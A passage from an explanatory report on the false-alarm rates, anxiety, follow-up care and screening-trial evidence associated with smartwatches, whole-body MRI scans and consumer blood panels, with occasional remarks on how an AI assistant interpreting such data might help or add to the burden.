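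The monitor alerted 1,480 people in whom the specialists did not confirm atrial fibrillation, or 41% of the 3,600 people without a confirmed case. Even an accurate device can produce this result, because small chances of a false alarm add up over many measurements, as they do over 20 blood tests.

Someone who followed the Omron instructions made about 360 recordings in three months. If each recording had an independent 0.15% chance of a false alarm (a specificity of 99.85%), 42% of healthy users would get at least one in that time, close to the share observed. After a year at the same pace, 89% would have had at least one.

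The real error rate per recording was probably somewhat higher than 0.15%, because people skip measurements and false alarms cluster. Clustering also slows the rise in the share of people ever flagged, but that share cannot fall, and every flag stays in a person's record.

Johnson and colleagues report that software reading ECG recordings without human help raised 12 false alarms per 1,000 days of recording, compared with five for technicians. Over a week of monitoring, 8% of patients would have a false alarm with the software and 3% with the technicians. Both figures for the software are accurate, but a patient about to wear a monitor for a week needs to know the weekly risk of 8%.

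More measurement also finds more real disease, particularly when the disease comes and goes. *Consumer-Led Screening for Atrial Fibrillation* (Guo, Zhang and Lip, 2022) extended the Huawei study to 2.85 million people. The device had flagged 0.10% of those who used it for up to 14 days, 0.97% of those in their second year and 3.86% of those who had used it for more than three years. These groups are different people, and long-term users may be older or more worried about their hearts, so the increase can't be attributed to time alone. The last group also has only 1,011 people.

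Most of those alerts seem to have been right. Clinicians confirmed atrial fibrillation in 4,903 of the 5,227 people they followed up, or 94%. The paper gives the follow-up rate as 53%, but that excludes 2,447 people who declined. Clinicians followed up 43% of all 12,244 people with an alert. Even if all the others were false alarms, 40% of the alerts were correct, still three times the share in the Omron study. The comparison shows how much an alert's accuracy depends on the rule for sending it. Huawei's software looks at the share of irregular readings, while the Omron monitor needed only one suspicious recording.

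People who measure more often also have more chances to get an alert. In a separate Huawei study of 75,918 people with a watch that takes blood pressure, 10.5% got a warning of possible hypertension, and people with more warnings measured more often (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Accessibility and usage patterns of wearable devices among Chinese adults*). A warning may also prompt people to measure more. An assistant that reports "three high readings this month, up from one" could therefore be describing a change in how often the user measures, so the share of readings that were high is a better guide.

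### Incidental findings from scans

A whole-body scan is like many tests at once, so it can flag a healthy person. Gibson, Paul and colleagues (2018), in *Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging*, combined 32 studies of 27,643 adults without symptoms who had an MRI scan for research, for work or because they had bought one. They counted a finding as potentially serious if the suspected condition could threaten someone's life or have a major effect on their body or quality of life.

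| Part of the body scanned | People with a potentially serious finding | Including findings of uncertain seriousness |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Chest | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Abdomen | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Brain and body together | 3.9% | 12.8% |

About half of the potentially serious findings were suspected cancers. Results varied widely between studies, and the margin of error for the 3.9% estimate runs from 0.4% to 27.1%.

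Few of the studies followed everybody up. In those that did, 48 of 234 potentially serious findings (20.5%) led to a serious diagnosis. If that share held for all brain and body scans, then among 1,000 people without symptoms, 39 would hear that they might have something serious, and about eight of them would have it. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the data are so limited that Gibson and colleagues deliberately avoided a more formal estimate of the 20.5%.

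The number of findings depends heavily on who reads the scans and what counts as worth reporting. *The impact of reporting magnetic resonance imaging incidental findings* reports that when radiologists systematically read the scans of 1,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large research project, about 18% had a potentially serious finding. Only about a fifth of potentially serious findings in UK Biobank led to a serious diagnosis (*Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*).

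*How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program* reports that up to 97% of people have a finding if every cyst and worn disc counts. Guniganti and Kierans (2026), in *Reply to Letter to the Editor*, respond that only 10% to 25% are clinically significant or need follow-up. They add that nurse practitioners at their hospital explain the results and say clearly whether anything further is necessary. An assistant that receives the full radiology report also has to identify which findings matter, because if it gives them all equal weight, almost every user will seem to have something wrong.

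Estimates of how many people have cancer agree more closely. Fred Hutch's *Whole-body MRI and cancer screening* (2025) describes a meta-analysis in which 2% of 5,809 people without symptoms had a finding suspicious for cancer, and tissue samples confirmed cancer in 1.5% of 3,287. The two percentages come from different numbers of people, so dividing one by the other does not give the share of suspicious findings that were cancer. A more recent meta-analysis gives a confirmed rate of 1.57%.

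That is higher than the eight in 1,000 calculated above for serious diagnoses of every kind. People who seek out a scan may be older or have relatives with cancer, which could explain some of the difference. The small number of findings with complete follow-up in the earlier review could also explain it.

### Scans that people buy for themselves

Prenuvo, one of the companies that now sell whole-body scans directly to consumers, has published results from a single clinic in Canada. About half of the biopsies that followed its scans showed cancer or another mass that needed treatment, according to HIT Consultant (2025). By the time they order a biopsy, doctors have used further scans and consultations to dismiss the less suspicious findings, so the share of all worrying findings that prove serious must be lower than half unless every one of them led to a biopsy.

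In a press release on the study, carried by Healthcare Dive (2025), Prenuvo also reports that 99.8% of people with a clear scan remained free of cancer for at least a year. This figure should be compared with the rate among similar people who never had a scan. If 99.5% of them would also go a year without a cancer diagnosis, a clear scan lowers the estimated risk from 5 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. That is useful information, but much less dramatic than 99.8% suggests. A year is also too short for many slow-growing cancers to become apparent.

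In *Letter to the Editor*, Chodakiewitz, Durand and Exuzides (2025), who all work for Prenuvo, object to calling the 1.57% detection rate "modest". They note that mammography finds breast cancer in about 0.4% to 0.5% of screens, and that scans of heavy smokers' lungs find cancer in about 0.8% to 1.1%. But a whole-body scan looks for many cancers at once, so it would be expected to find more than a test for one. A higher detection rate also isn't necessarily better for patients, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding more of those raises the rate while doing more damage.

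Researchers can now study much larger groups of customers. *Real-World Evidence from 80,000+ Whole-Body MRIs* (Datta, Chodakiewitz and colleagues, 2026) analysed radiologists' classifications of scans from more than 80,000 people without symptoms. Samples of this size could greatly narrow the margin of error on how many people have a finding. But a radiologist's classification is not a diagnosis, so to estimate how many findings prove serious, researchers still need to know what happened to the customers afterwards. That information may be missing if a customer has a biopsy at a hospital that doesn't report the result to the scan provider.

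### Broad blood panels

Based on reference intervals, a blood panel of 50 independent tests would give 92% of healthy people at least one abnormal result, which is close to the 97% of whole-body scans with some incidental finding. Among 1,000 healthy people, the panel would produce about 2,500 abnormal results.

A radiologist decides which findings on a scan deserve a mention, while a laboratory report automatically marks every value outside the reference range. Customers of consumer blood-testing services may see those marks before any clinician has reviewed them. An assistant may then be the first to judge which ones matter, without having examined the person.

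The simplest follow-up is to repeat the test. This helps most for tests with a high individuality index, such as potassium or glucose. Among healthy people whose first result on one of these tests was outside the range, about 82% would have a second result inside it. For some red blood cell measures, which have a low index, only about half would. Both figures assume bell-curve variation and no change in health between the tests. A repeat therefore removes many false alarms, but a second abnormal result doesn't establish disease, because some healthy people's usual values are just outside the range.

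Researchers can't determine by arithmetic alone how many abnormal results lead to a serious diagnosis. They have to follow everyone with a finding until the outcome is known, as in the studies behind the figure of 48 out of 234. For a consumer panel, they would also need to follow a sample of customers with normal results to find the cases the panel missed.

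## Surveys and care records: anxiety, visits and further tests

Whether an assistant should mention a possible problem depends partly on H, the harm a false alarm does. The examples so far used an assumed value for H. Surveys and care records give some idea of the real harm, which includes worry, appointments, tests and sometimes procedures. Nearly all of this evidence comes from watches, home monitors and ordinary medical testing, not from assistants. Much of it compares people who chose to monitor themselves with people who didn't.

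### Worry after an irregular-pulse alert

The MIPACT study gave 6,765 patients of the University of Michigan's health system an Apple Watch and a home blood pressure monitor, both of which could warn of an irregular pulse. From March to July 2019, the researchers asked people enrolling to contact them about any such alert. *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals* (Pastapur, Pescatore and colleagues, 2023) reports what happened to those who did.

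Of the 2,615 people who enrolled in those months, 97 got in touch. The researchers excluded anyone who was under 22, had a history of atrial fibrillation or stroke, or took anticoagulants, which left 86. They reached 76 of these people and measured their anxiety about the alert with a modified version of the GAD-7, a standard seven-question scale that runs from 0 to 21. Thirty-two of the 76 (42.1%) reported anxiety, which was mild in 26 and moderate in six. The average score was 4.27, just below the threshold of 5 for mild anxiety.

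The 42% figure isn't a reliable estimate of how many watch owners worry when they get an alert, because 71 of the 86 people got theirs from the blood pressure monitor alone and only one got it from the watch alone. The study also missed anyone who ignored an alert. If another 76 people ignored one without worrying, the true share would be 21%.

The researchers didn't measure anxiety before the alert either, and some of these people were probably anxious already. In *Technology engagement is associated with higher perceived physical well-being in stroke patients* (Mensah Otabil, Dai and colleagues, 2023), about a third of the stroke survivors had at least mild anxiety before they received a watch. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because stroke survivors are a more anxious group than most and MIPACT used a modified scale. But some of the 32 might have had similar scores without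 any alert.

Few of the people who got in touch turned out to have atrial fibrillation. Two saw their own doctors, who diagnosed it. The researchers asked the other 74 for ECGs from their watches, and 59 sent at least one. Fifty-two of them were in normal rhythm, two had a slow but regular rhythm, two had inconclusive recordings and three appeared to have atrial fibrillation. Pastapur and colleagues add these three to the two already diagnosed and count five cases. A seven-day monitor confirmed only two of the three, so a stricter count is four.

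Three years later, medical records showed one further case. That is reassuring, but a records search can't find undiagnosed cases, and 15 people never sent an ECG.

### Fright and lasting anxiety

The usual form of the GAD-7 measures how often seven symptoms, such as uncontrollable worry, have bothered someone over the past two weeks. A person who was terrified for one evening could answer truthfully and score close to zero. MIPACT's questions were about the alert itself, so they were more likely to pick up a brief fright. The researchers didn't repeat the questions after people learned that their ECGs were normal, so we can't tell from the study how long the worry lasted.

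Tran, Filippaios and colleagues (2023), in *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches*, looked for longer-lasting effects in the same project that Mensah Otabil and colleagues used. The project gave stroke survivors a watch that checked for atrial fibrillation and an ECG patch that could show whether each alert was right. Over 14 days, 15 of 85 people got an alert, and for ten of those 15 the patch showed no atrial fibrillation.

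Anxiety scores in these ten fell by 1.1 points compared with the 70 people who got no alert, a difference that chance could easily explain. The margin of error runs from a fall of 3.6 points to a rise of 1.4. A large average increase is therefore unlikely, but one person could still have been badly affected. If one of the ten had become severely anxious, scoring 10 points higher, and the other nine had not changed, the average would have risen by only one point.

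The false alerts did seem to affect how people saw their health. Compared with people who got no alert, the ten rated their physical health 7.5 points lower on a 100-point scale and reported less confidence in managing their symptoms. Rated health fell by 14 points in the five people who got more than two false alerts (one person got 13) and by one point in the other five. This pattern fits the idea that the effect grows with repeated alerts.

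However, the study tested six outcomes on ten people. The result for confidence (P = 0.004) would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests, but the result for physical health (P = 0.02) would not. Extra heartbeats and similar irregularities could also explain both the alerts and the lower ratings, since they caused 11 of the 35 false alerts and some people can feel them. Noisy signals caused another 19, and the researchers later showed that better software would have cut the total from 35 to six.

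Mensah Otabil and colleagues tested whether using a smartwatch is more stressful for people who haven't owned one before. All 96 participants in their analysis received a watch, and 24 had previously owned one. Over 44 days, anxiety changed by about the same amount in both groups, and the 0.9-point difference could easily be due to chance. This suggests that inexperience doesn't make monitoring much more stressful, though the sample was small and the researchers didn't adjust for other differences between the groups. Because everyone had a watch, the study can't show whether having one raises anxiety. Paul, Tran and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned stroke survivors to receive a smartwatch or not, and found no statistically significant difference in anxiety (*Anxiety, patient activation, and quality of life among stroke survivors prescribed smartwatches*).

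These results are compatible with MIPACT's, because an alert may frighten many people briefly without making most of them anxious in general. Interviews with patients fit this view. In *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, people who recorded their own ECGs felt safe when the software called a recording normal and anxious when it called one abnormal. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research in hospitals, found that patients generally reported little distress, particularly when they could see that staff were watching the data and responding. Anxiety usually came from seeing an abnormal reading or not knowing what the data meant.

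An owner at home has no nurse to ask, and an assistant might help or do harm there. *Patient Perspectives on Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Atrial Fibrillation Self-Management*, which is closer to that situation than the watch studies, reports interviews with patients who had received automated phone calls about managing their condition. They valued the link to a hospital and wanted the system to converse more naturally and take more account of their own health. Some said being able to check their heart rhythm was reassuring. But interviews can't measure how much anxiety or extra care a system causes, and the calls did not interpret years of personal data. None of the studies in this section measured anxiety or visits after an assistant had read a user's record.

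People can draw frightening conclusions even from normal readings. *The electrocardiogram on the wrist* (Zenzes, Seba and Portocarrero Vivero-Fäh, 2023) describes a 27-year-old man with no known illness who had pain in the left side of his chest. He read too much into unremarkable ECGs from his watch, panicked and went to an emergency department. A correct explanation of the recordings might have prevented the panic, but he might still have needed the visit, because an assistant can't rule out every serious cause of chest pain from a normal watch ECG alone.

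### Whether anxious people monitor more

People who already have atrial fibrillation often use watches to track it. In *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being*, Rosman, Lampert and colleagues (2024) surveyed 172 such patients, with an average age of 73, and linked their answers to their medical records. Eighty-three used or had used a wearable device.

The wearable users reported more preoccupation with their heart symptoms than non-users did. They averaged 1.52 on that part of a heart anxiety questionnaire, against 1.33 for non-users, according to AJMC's *Wearable Devices Heighten Symptom Monitoring, Health Care Visits for Atrial Fibrillation*. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, which means a randomly chosen user would score higher than a randomly chosen non-user about 59% of the time (50% would mean no difference). The users were also more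 concerned about their treatment.

One in five users reported intense fear and anxiety after an alert about an irregular rhythm, and 15% always felt anxious, scared or concerned after an alert about a high or low heart rate. Yet 64% said the device made them feel safe. The same person can feel both, since a watch may be comforting on most days and frightening when it sends an alert. A survey therefore needs to cover both alerts and overall satisfaction to capture both reactions.

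The comparison between users and non-users can't show that watches cause preoccupation, because anxious patients may be more likely to buy one. Suppose 30% of patients are very anxious about their hearts, and 60% of these anxious patients buy a watch, compared with 42% of the others. Then 38% of watch owners would be very anxious, against 23% of non-owners, even if the watch had no effect on anyone. Rosman and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that fear and uncertainty may lead some patients to monitor themselves constantly in an attempt to control their distress (quoted in HCPLive's *Wearable heart rate tracking linked to increased anxiety in AFib patients*).

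Both explanations could be true at once. An anxious patient may buy a watch and check it often. More checking produces more odd readings, as it did in the Omron study, and the odd readings give the patient more reason to check. In the survey, 45% of users checked their heart rate or took an ECG every day, while 19% checked only when they had symptoms.

Some people check often for reasons other than anxiety. In *Experiences of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Using Technology to Personalize Self-Care Decision-Making*, patients described using their devices to confirm what they felt and to decide when to cut back on alcohol, caffeine or commitments. Patients who had episodes without symptoms valued being told about those episodes.

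An assistant could find out which kind of user it has by asking why they are checking. If someone asks about the same normal heart rate for the tenth time that day, their reason for checking probably needs more attention than the rate. Measuring people's anxiety before they get a watch and again several months later would help researchers separate the two explanations.

The sample also limits what the survey can show. Only 24% of the invited patients completed it, and all of them attended a specialist heart rhythm clinic. In an editorial, heart specialists Christopher Cheung and Mussa Saad called the findings "provocative" but "subject to multiple biases", according to Healio (2024).

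### Visits and procedures among wearable users

Rosman and colleagues also matched users with similar non-users and counted their care related to atrial fibrillation over nine months. Wang, Nielsen and colleagues made a similar comparison over 90 days, using University of Utah health system records (*Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use*, 2021). Both studies found more ablations among users. An ablation destroys small areas of heart tissue to stop the irregular rhythm.

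| Study and measure | Wearable users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Wang: had an ablation | 17.6% | 7.4% |
| Wang: had a cardioversion (usually a shock to restore normal rhythm) | 14.4% | 8.4% |
| Wang: telephone notes per patient | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| Wang: average pulse, beats per minute | 75.0 | 75.8 |
| Rosman: outpatient visits per patient | 2.04 | 1.33 |
| Rosman: rhythm tests and procedures per patient | 1.84 | 1.00 |
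| Rosman: messages to clinicians per patient | 3.59 | 2.41 |

The Utah study started with 16,320 atrial fibrillation patients, but its comparison includes only 125 wearable users and 500 non-users. The difference in ablations therefore comes from 22 procedures among users and 37 among non-users, counting one per patient. Overall care use differed only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 6, users averaged 3.55 and non-users 3.27, and the median was 3 in both groups.

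The extra procedures may still have helped patients, even though pulse rates were similar. Wang and colleagues chose pulse because clinics measure it at almost every visit and because it helps predict how patients with atrial fibrillation will do. But doctors perform ablations mainly to reduce irregular rhythms and symptoms. A patient whose heart now beats regularly at 75 beats per minute has the same pulse rate as one whose heart still beats irregularly but is kept at 75 by medicine.

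Rosman and colleagues found that users sent their clinics more messages, while Wang and colleagues found no increase in telephone notes, which they regard as evidence against the fear that wearables will flood clinics with calls. The results may differ because a patient who sends a message through an online portal may not phone. Neither study shows how many of the contacts were necessary. UNC Health's *Wearable devices can increase health anxiety could they adversely affect health* (2024) makes the same point about the 20% of users who routinely contacted their doctors after an abnormal reading.

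### What matching cannot remove

Before matching, the Utah patients with and without wearables differed greatly. The users were six years younger on average and lived in better-off areas. Nearly 10% of them had already had an ablation, compared with 1.6% of non-users, and their records contained a median of 13 telephone notes, compared with one. Without matching, much of the difference in care would have looked like an effect of the wearable.

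Wang and colleagues used propensity scores to make the groups more alike. A statistical model estimated the probability that each patient used a wearable, based on their recorded age, sex, neighbourhood, illnesses, medicines and earlier care. The researchers then paired each user with four non-users whose estimated probabilities were close. In the matched groups, 12.0% of users and 11.2% of non-users had had an earlier ablation, and most other differences also disappeared.

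This balances only the variables in the model. Wang and colleagues couldn't reliably tell from the records what symptoms people had or why they sought care, both of which affect the decision to have an ablation. Suppose 23.2% of patients whose symptoms have recently got worse have an ablation within 90 days, compared with 4.6% of other patients. If 70% of the wearable users and 15% of the non-users had worsening symptoms, 17.6% of users and 7.4% of non-users would have an ablation, the same rates as in the study, even if the watch had no effect.

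A gap between 70% and 15% is large, so worsening symptoms may not explain the whole difference. But the way the researchers identified users would probably produce some gap by itself. They searched clinical notes for the names of devices, and a doctor is more likely to write "Apple Watch" when a patient has brought in a worrying reading. Follow-up for users began on the date of the first such note, while for non-users it began at an appointment for atrial fibrillation, which may have been routine. Patients who wore a watch but never mentioned it were counted as non-users, an error that would usually make the groups look more alike than they are.

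Medical care could also lead people to use a wearable. A cardiologist considering an ablation might suggest a watch to record the patient's episodes, or recommend one afterwards to check whether the episodes have stopped. The record would then show a wearable user with more procedures, even though the procedure was the reason for the watch.

### Tests after an abnormal pulse reading

Records of people who sought care because of a watch reading show more directly which tests follow. In *Clinical evaluation and diagnostic yield following evaluation of abnormal pulse*, Wyatt, Poole and colleagues (2020) searched the Mayo Clinic's notes for the four months after Apple released its irregular rhythm alerts and found 264 patients with an abnormal pulse reading from an Apple Watch. The notes explicitly mentioned an alert for only 41 of them, and others may have noticed the reading when they checked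 their own pulse.

About 60% of the 264 had a full ECG, 39% wore a heart monitor for a longer recording, 24% had a chest X-ray and 23% had blood tests. In the emergency department, 71% had blood tests, compared with 13% in primary care, and 62% had a chest X-ray, compared with 18%. Emergency patients were probably more ill, but some of the gap may reflect routine practice in each place. An assistant's advice about where to go could therefore affect how many tests someone has, as well as how soon they see a doctor.

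Doctors found a new heart rhythm problem that called for action in 30 of the 264 patients (11%), including 13 with atrial fibrillation. Of the 41 patients with a documented alert, six had such a problem, so doctors evaluated about seven people for each diagnosis. Of the 15 people who had an alert but no symptoms, only one was diagnosed. By the threshold rule, a 1 in 15 chance justifies an evaluation if finding the problem does at least 14 times as much good as an unnecessary evaluation does harm. But an estimate based on one case in 15 is very uncertain, and the number of evaluations per diagnosis could plausibly be anywhere from three to nearly 300.

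Not all of the other 89% of patients had false alarms. Fifty-eight of the 264 already had a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, so their alerts may have been correct without giving their doctors new information. Some of the others may have had an episode that ended before the visit. Apple didn't intend the alert for people with known atrial fibrillation or for those under 22, who made up another 9% of the patients. An assistant that knows a user's age and diagnoses could explain when the alert wasn't designed for that user.

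The Mayo records leave out people who got an alert but did not seek care. Wyatt and colleagues note that 57% of alerted participants in the Apple study reported seeking care from a local provider, and that 36% of those received a recommendation for further tests. In the Omron study, fewer than a quarter sought care. The total burden on clinics depends as much on the share of alerted people who seek care as on the number of tests per patient.

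Some doctors act on wearable data without ordering more tests. In *Wearables in Wales*, a 2022 survey of 25 hospital consultants, 84% received at least one new referral a month that involved a wearable. Eleven of the 25 had diagnosed atrial fibrillation from a patient's device alone, and ten of those 11 prescribed anticoagulants or changed medicines without further investigation. This may be reasonable when the device records an ECG that a specialist can read. It would be much riskier with an irregular-pulse alert, because an optical sensor measures the heart's rhythm only indirectly and anticoagulants can cause serious bleeding.

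### Chains of follow-up after incidental findings

One unexpected result can lead to a repeat test, a scan, a referral and a biopsy. Researchers call this a cascade of care. Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019), in *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, asked 376 American internists about cascades they had seen in their own patients.

Of the doctors surveyed, 94% had seen cascades that found nothing important and treatable, and 91% had seen cascades that found something important and treatable. The fruitless ones were more common, with 31% of doctors seeing one at least monthly, compared with 15% for the useful ones. More than three quarters of the doctors had seen a cascade lead to an invasive test, and about half had seen one put a patient in hospital.

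The doctors reported several kinds of harm to patients:

| Harm to patients | Doctors who reported it |
|---|---|
| Any harm | 86.7% |
| Psychological harm | 68.4% |
| Burden of treatment | 65.4% |
| Financial burden | 57.5% |
| Physical harm | 15.6% |
| Death | 0.2% |

These are shares of doctors, not of patients or cascades, so they don't mean that two thirds of incidental findings cause psychological harm. If only 5% of cascades caused such harm, a doctor who had seen 24 cascades would have a 71% chance of having seen at least one harmful one, which is close to the 68% in the survey. Doctors may also remember harmful cascades better than harmless ones, or fail to hear about a patient's worry.

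The questions about each doctor's most recent cascade avoid part of this problem. Doctors reported some harm to the patient or themselves in 87% of the cascades that found nothing important and in 82% of the cascades that found something important. A useful discovery doesn't prevent the harm, although it may well justify it. The definition of harm was broad and included a doctor's frustration and wasted time.

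Doctors often continued a cascade for reasons other than the strength of the evidence. Of those who investigated their most recent incidental finding, 59% said it seemed clinically important, but 44% cited local custom, 31% feared a lawsuit and 20% said the patient had asked. An assistant could add to these patient requests by telling users to ask for a test. More than half of the doctors knew of no guideline for the finding. Their most popular remedy, which 67% supported, was to print evidence-based next steps on the laboratory or radiology report. An assistant could give users similar advice where good guidelines exist, but where none exists it should say so instead of inventing a standard next step.

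Researchers can use claims and billing records to count follow-up care without relying on doctors' memories. In *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing*, Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2020) studied 75,275 Medicare patients aged 66 or over who had an annual wellness visit. They found that 19% received at least one routine ECG, urine test or thyroid test that they classed as low-value. Consumer blood panels extend this kind of testing to people who haven't seen a doctor.

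Follow-up care can cost much more than the original test. *Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Test for Prostate Cancer Screening* examined a blood test for prostate cancer in men aged 70 or over, for whom several guidelines advise against routine screening. Every dollar spent on the test led to another six dollars of related care. The paper estimates that in traditional Medicare, tests costing $46.5 million a year could lead to more than $275 million of follow-up. There is no reason to expect the same ratio for a general panel, because some men have biopsies after a prostate test, but if it did apply, a $119 panel would lead to about $700 of further care.

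However, the men who had the prostate test did not use more health care overall. They may have been healthier in other respects, or the follow-up may have replaced other appointments. Adding up the care that follows a test can therefore overstate how much the test increases total care.

Sometimes nobody follows up a finding that deserves it. In *Neoplastic Incidentalomas in the Emergency Department*, a study of possible tumours found unexpectedly during emergency care, 72% of the patients went home directly from the emergency department, and most discharge summaries contained no follow-up plan. The researchers estimate that 15% to 20% of the cases could be overdiagnosis, the detection of disease that would never have caused harm. Many of the others presumably needed at least a reminder. An assistant that reads old reports could provide one, as ChatGPT did when it found the forgotten recommendation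 in the tonsil biopsy report of Amy Gleason's daughter. It would have to check whether a later scan or appointment had already settled the question, to avoid prompting needless tests and visits.

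## Randomised trials: what happens when people are assigned to be monitored

In the Utah records, worsening symptoms may explain why wearable users had more ablations than similar non-users. If researchers instead assign watches at random, worsening symptoms will be about equally common in both groups, as will anxiety, wealth and anything else that nobody recorded. Any later difference in worry, treatment or health must then come from the watch or from chance.

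Randomisation works only if researchers compare everyone as assigned, including people who didn't wear the watch. A randomised trial can also contain comparisons that aren't random. *Three year clinical outcomes in a nationwide, observational, siteless clinical trial* (Steinhubl, Waalen and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial that assigned members of a US health plan to immediate or delayed screening with an ECG patch. To study outcomes after three years, the researchers combined the 1,718 people from both groups who had worn a patch. That part of the trial is observational, because people who agree to wear a patch may differ from those who don't.

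Nearly all the randomised evidence on monitoring comes from screening older people for atrial fibrillation (AF). None of the trials below tested an assistant.

### The main screening trials

The LOOP trial enrolled 6,004 Danes aged 70 to 90 who had at least one other risk factor for stroke. A quarter received an implant that records the heart rhythm continuously. STROKESTOP assigned 28,768 Swedes aged 75 or 76 to be invited to screening or not. Those who accepted the invitation recorded a handheld ECG twice a day for two weeks. The trial also offered anticoagulants to people with known but untreated AF (Svennberg and Braunschweig, 2021, *Screening for atrial fibrillation*). STROKESTOP II began with a blood test for strain on the heart, and people with a low result recorded only one ECG.

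GUARD-AF gave people aged 70 or over an ECG patch for 14 days, but the COVID-19 pandemic ended recruitment early. VITAL-AF offered older patients a handheld ECG at ordinary primary care visits.

The table gives hazard ratios for stroke, with 95% confidence intervals (margins of error) in brackets. A ratio below 1 means the screened group had a lower rate of stroke. The Swedish figures come from Bonander, Jakobsson and colleagues (2025), in *Atrial fibrillation screening for stroke prevention*, and those for GUARD-AF from Healio's *Mass ECG screening for atrial fibrillation in older adults* (2024). The LOOP figure is instead a risk ratio, calculated from the counts in *Opportunistic and systematic screening for atrial fibrillation in adults*. Those counts include the few clots that lodged elsewhere in the body.

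| Trial | Participants | New AF diagnoses | Stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKESTOP | 28,768 | 3.0% of those screened | 0.91 (0.83–1.00) |
| STROKESTOP II | 28,712 | not compared here | 0.96 (0.86–1.07) |
| LOOP | 6,004 | 31.8% against 12.2% | 0.80 (0.62–1.04) |
| GUARD-AF | 11,905 | 52% more with screening | 1.10 (0.69–1.75) |
| VITAL-AF | over 30,000 | no clear difference | unpublished in early 2025 |

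In STROKESTOP, the difference was about one fewer stroke for every 1,000 people followed for a year. The hazard ratio for its main outcome, which combined stroke, clots, death and hospital treatment for bleeding, was 0.96 (0.92–1.00). GUARD-AF found no clear effect on bleeding, with a hazard ratio of 0.87 (0.60–1.26).

*Clinical outcomes of atrial fibrillation screening* (Langén, Winstén and colleagues, 2025) pooled seven trials with 76,458 participants, including every trial in the table except VITAL-AF. Screening lowered the risk of stroke or a clot elsewhere by about 7% (risk ratio 0.932, 0.873–0.996). The ratio was 0.996 (0.935–1.060) for major bleeding and 0.987 (0.945–1.031) for death. Screening probably has a small benefit for stroke, but the evidence is fragile. Excluding LOOP barely changes the ratio, to 0.942 (0.880–1.008), but the result is no longer statistically significant.

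Among 75-year-olds with a 10% risk of stroke over ten years, a 7% reduction means that offering screening to 148 people prevents one stroke. The confidence interval runs from 79 people to 2,501.

Only about half of the people invited to the Swedish trials attended, so the results understate what screening does for someone who takes part. One correction divides the logarithm of the hazard ratio by the share who attended. For STROKESTOP, ln(0.91) is −0.094, and dividing by 0.513 gives −0.184, or a hazard ratio of 0.83. Bonander and colleagues applied corrections of this kind to six trials, and the pooled hazard ratio fell from 0.93 to 0.87 (0.77–0.98). The correction increases the uncertainty along with the effect, so it doesn't strengthen the evidence that screening works.

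### Trials of smartwatches

The Dutch EQUAL trial is the clearest test of whether wearing a smartwatch leads to more diagnoses of atrial fibrillation. The trial, reported in *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 437 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke and assigned half to wear an Apple Watch for six months. The wearers recorded an ECG when they had symptoms or the watch alerted them to an irregular pulse.

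The trial found new AF in 21 of 219 people with a watch (9.6%) and 5 of 218 without one (2.3%). The difference is 7.3 percentage points (2.9–11.7), and the hazard ratio is 4.40 (1.66–11.66). According to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*, 57% of the people diagnosed in the watch group had no symptoms, while everyone diagnosed in the control group had symptoms. Each group had two major heart or circulation events, so the trial can't show whether the extra diagnoses prevented any. Emergency visits were slightly less common with a watch, at 5.9% against 8.3%, but chance could easily explain the difference.

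Part of the fourfold difference comes from the short follow-up, because people in a control group also get diagnosed eventually. *Remote Screening for Asymptomatic Atrial Fibrillation*, by Wijesurendra, Pessoa-Amorim and colleagues, describes the AMALFI trial, which assigned older people from 27 UK practices to a 14-day ECG patch or usual care. After two and a half years, 6.8% of the patch group and 5.4% of the control group had a diagnosis, according to MedPath's *Remote ECG Patch Screening Shows Modest Increase in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*. The ratio was only 1.3, though the patch also monitored people for much less time than the watch did.

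The Heartline trial, with more than 34,000 participants, is large enough to provide more evidence about outcomes. TCTMD gave March 2026 as the date for its results. The trial assigned people aged 65 or over to a health app with an Apple Watch or to the app alone (*Rationale and Design of the Heartline Study*, 2023). Because both groups have the app, any encouragement it provides should affect them equally.

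Monitoring may help more when people already have a diagnosis and a specific question. The American College of Cardiology's *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow Up Post AFib Ablation* (2026) describes a randomised trial of patients who had just had an ablation. Watch ECGs led to earlier detection of returning rhythm problems and fewer unplanned hospital stays than standard care. The surveys and records in the previous section linked wearables to more care, but this trial shows that this need not happen when a watch is part of planned follow-up.

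### Why many more diagnoses prevent few strokes

Screening can prevent strokes only in the few people whose treatment it changes. About 3.7% of those screened in STROKESTOP started an anticoagulant, or roughly 1.9% of everyone invited. Suppose that these people would otherwise have had strokes at five times the average rate, and that treatment prevents two thirds of those strokes. Strokes among everyone invited would then fall by 0.019 × 5 × 2/3, or about 6%. These assumptions are generous, but the effect would still be hard to detect. If 5% of the control group have a stroke during a trial, the trial needs about 118,000 people to detect even a 7% reduction reliably, which is more than the seven pooled trials had in total.

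The English SAFER trial comes closest to that size, with over 89,000 participants at 197 practices (NIHR Cambridge Biomedical Research Centre, *Cambridge-led study becomes largest randomised atrial fibrillation screening trial ever undertaken*, 2025). Its follow-up should end in 2027.

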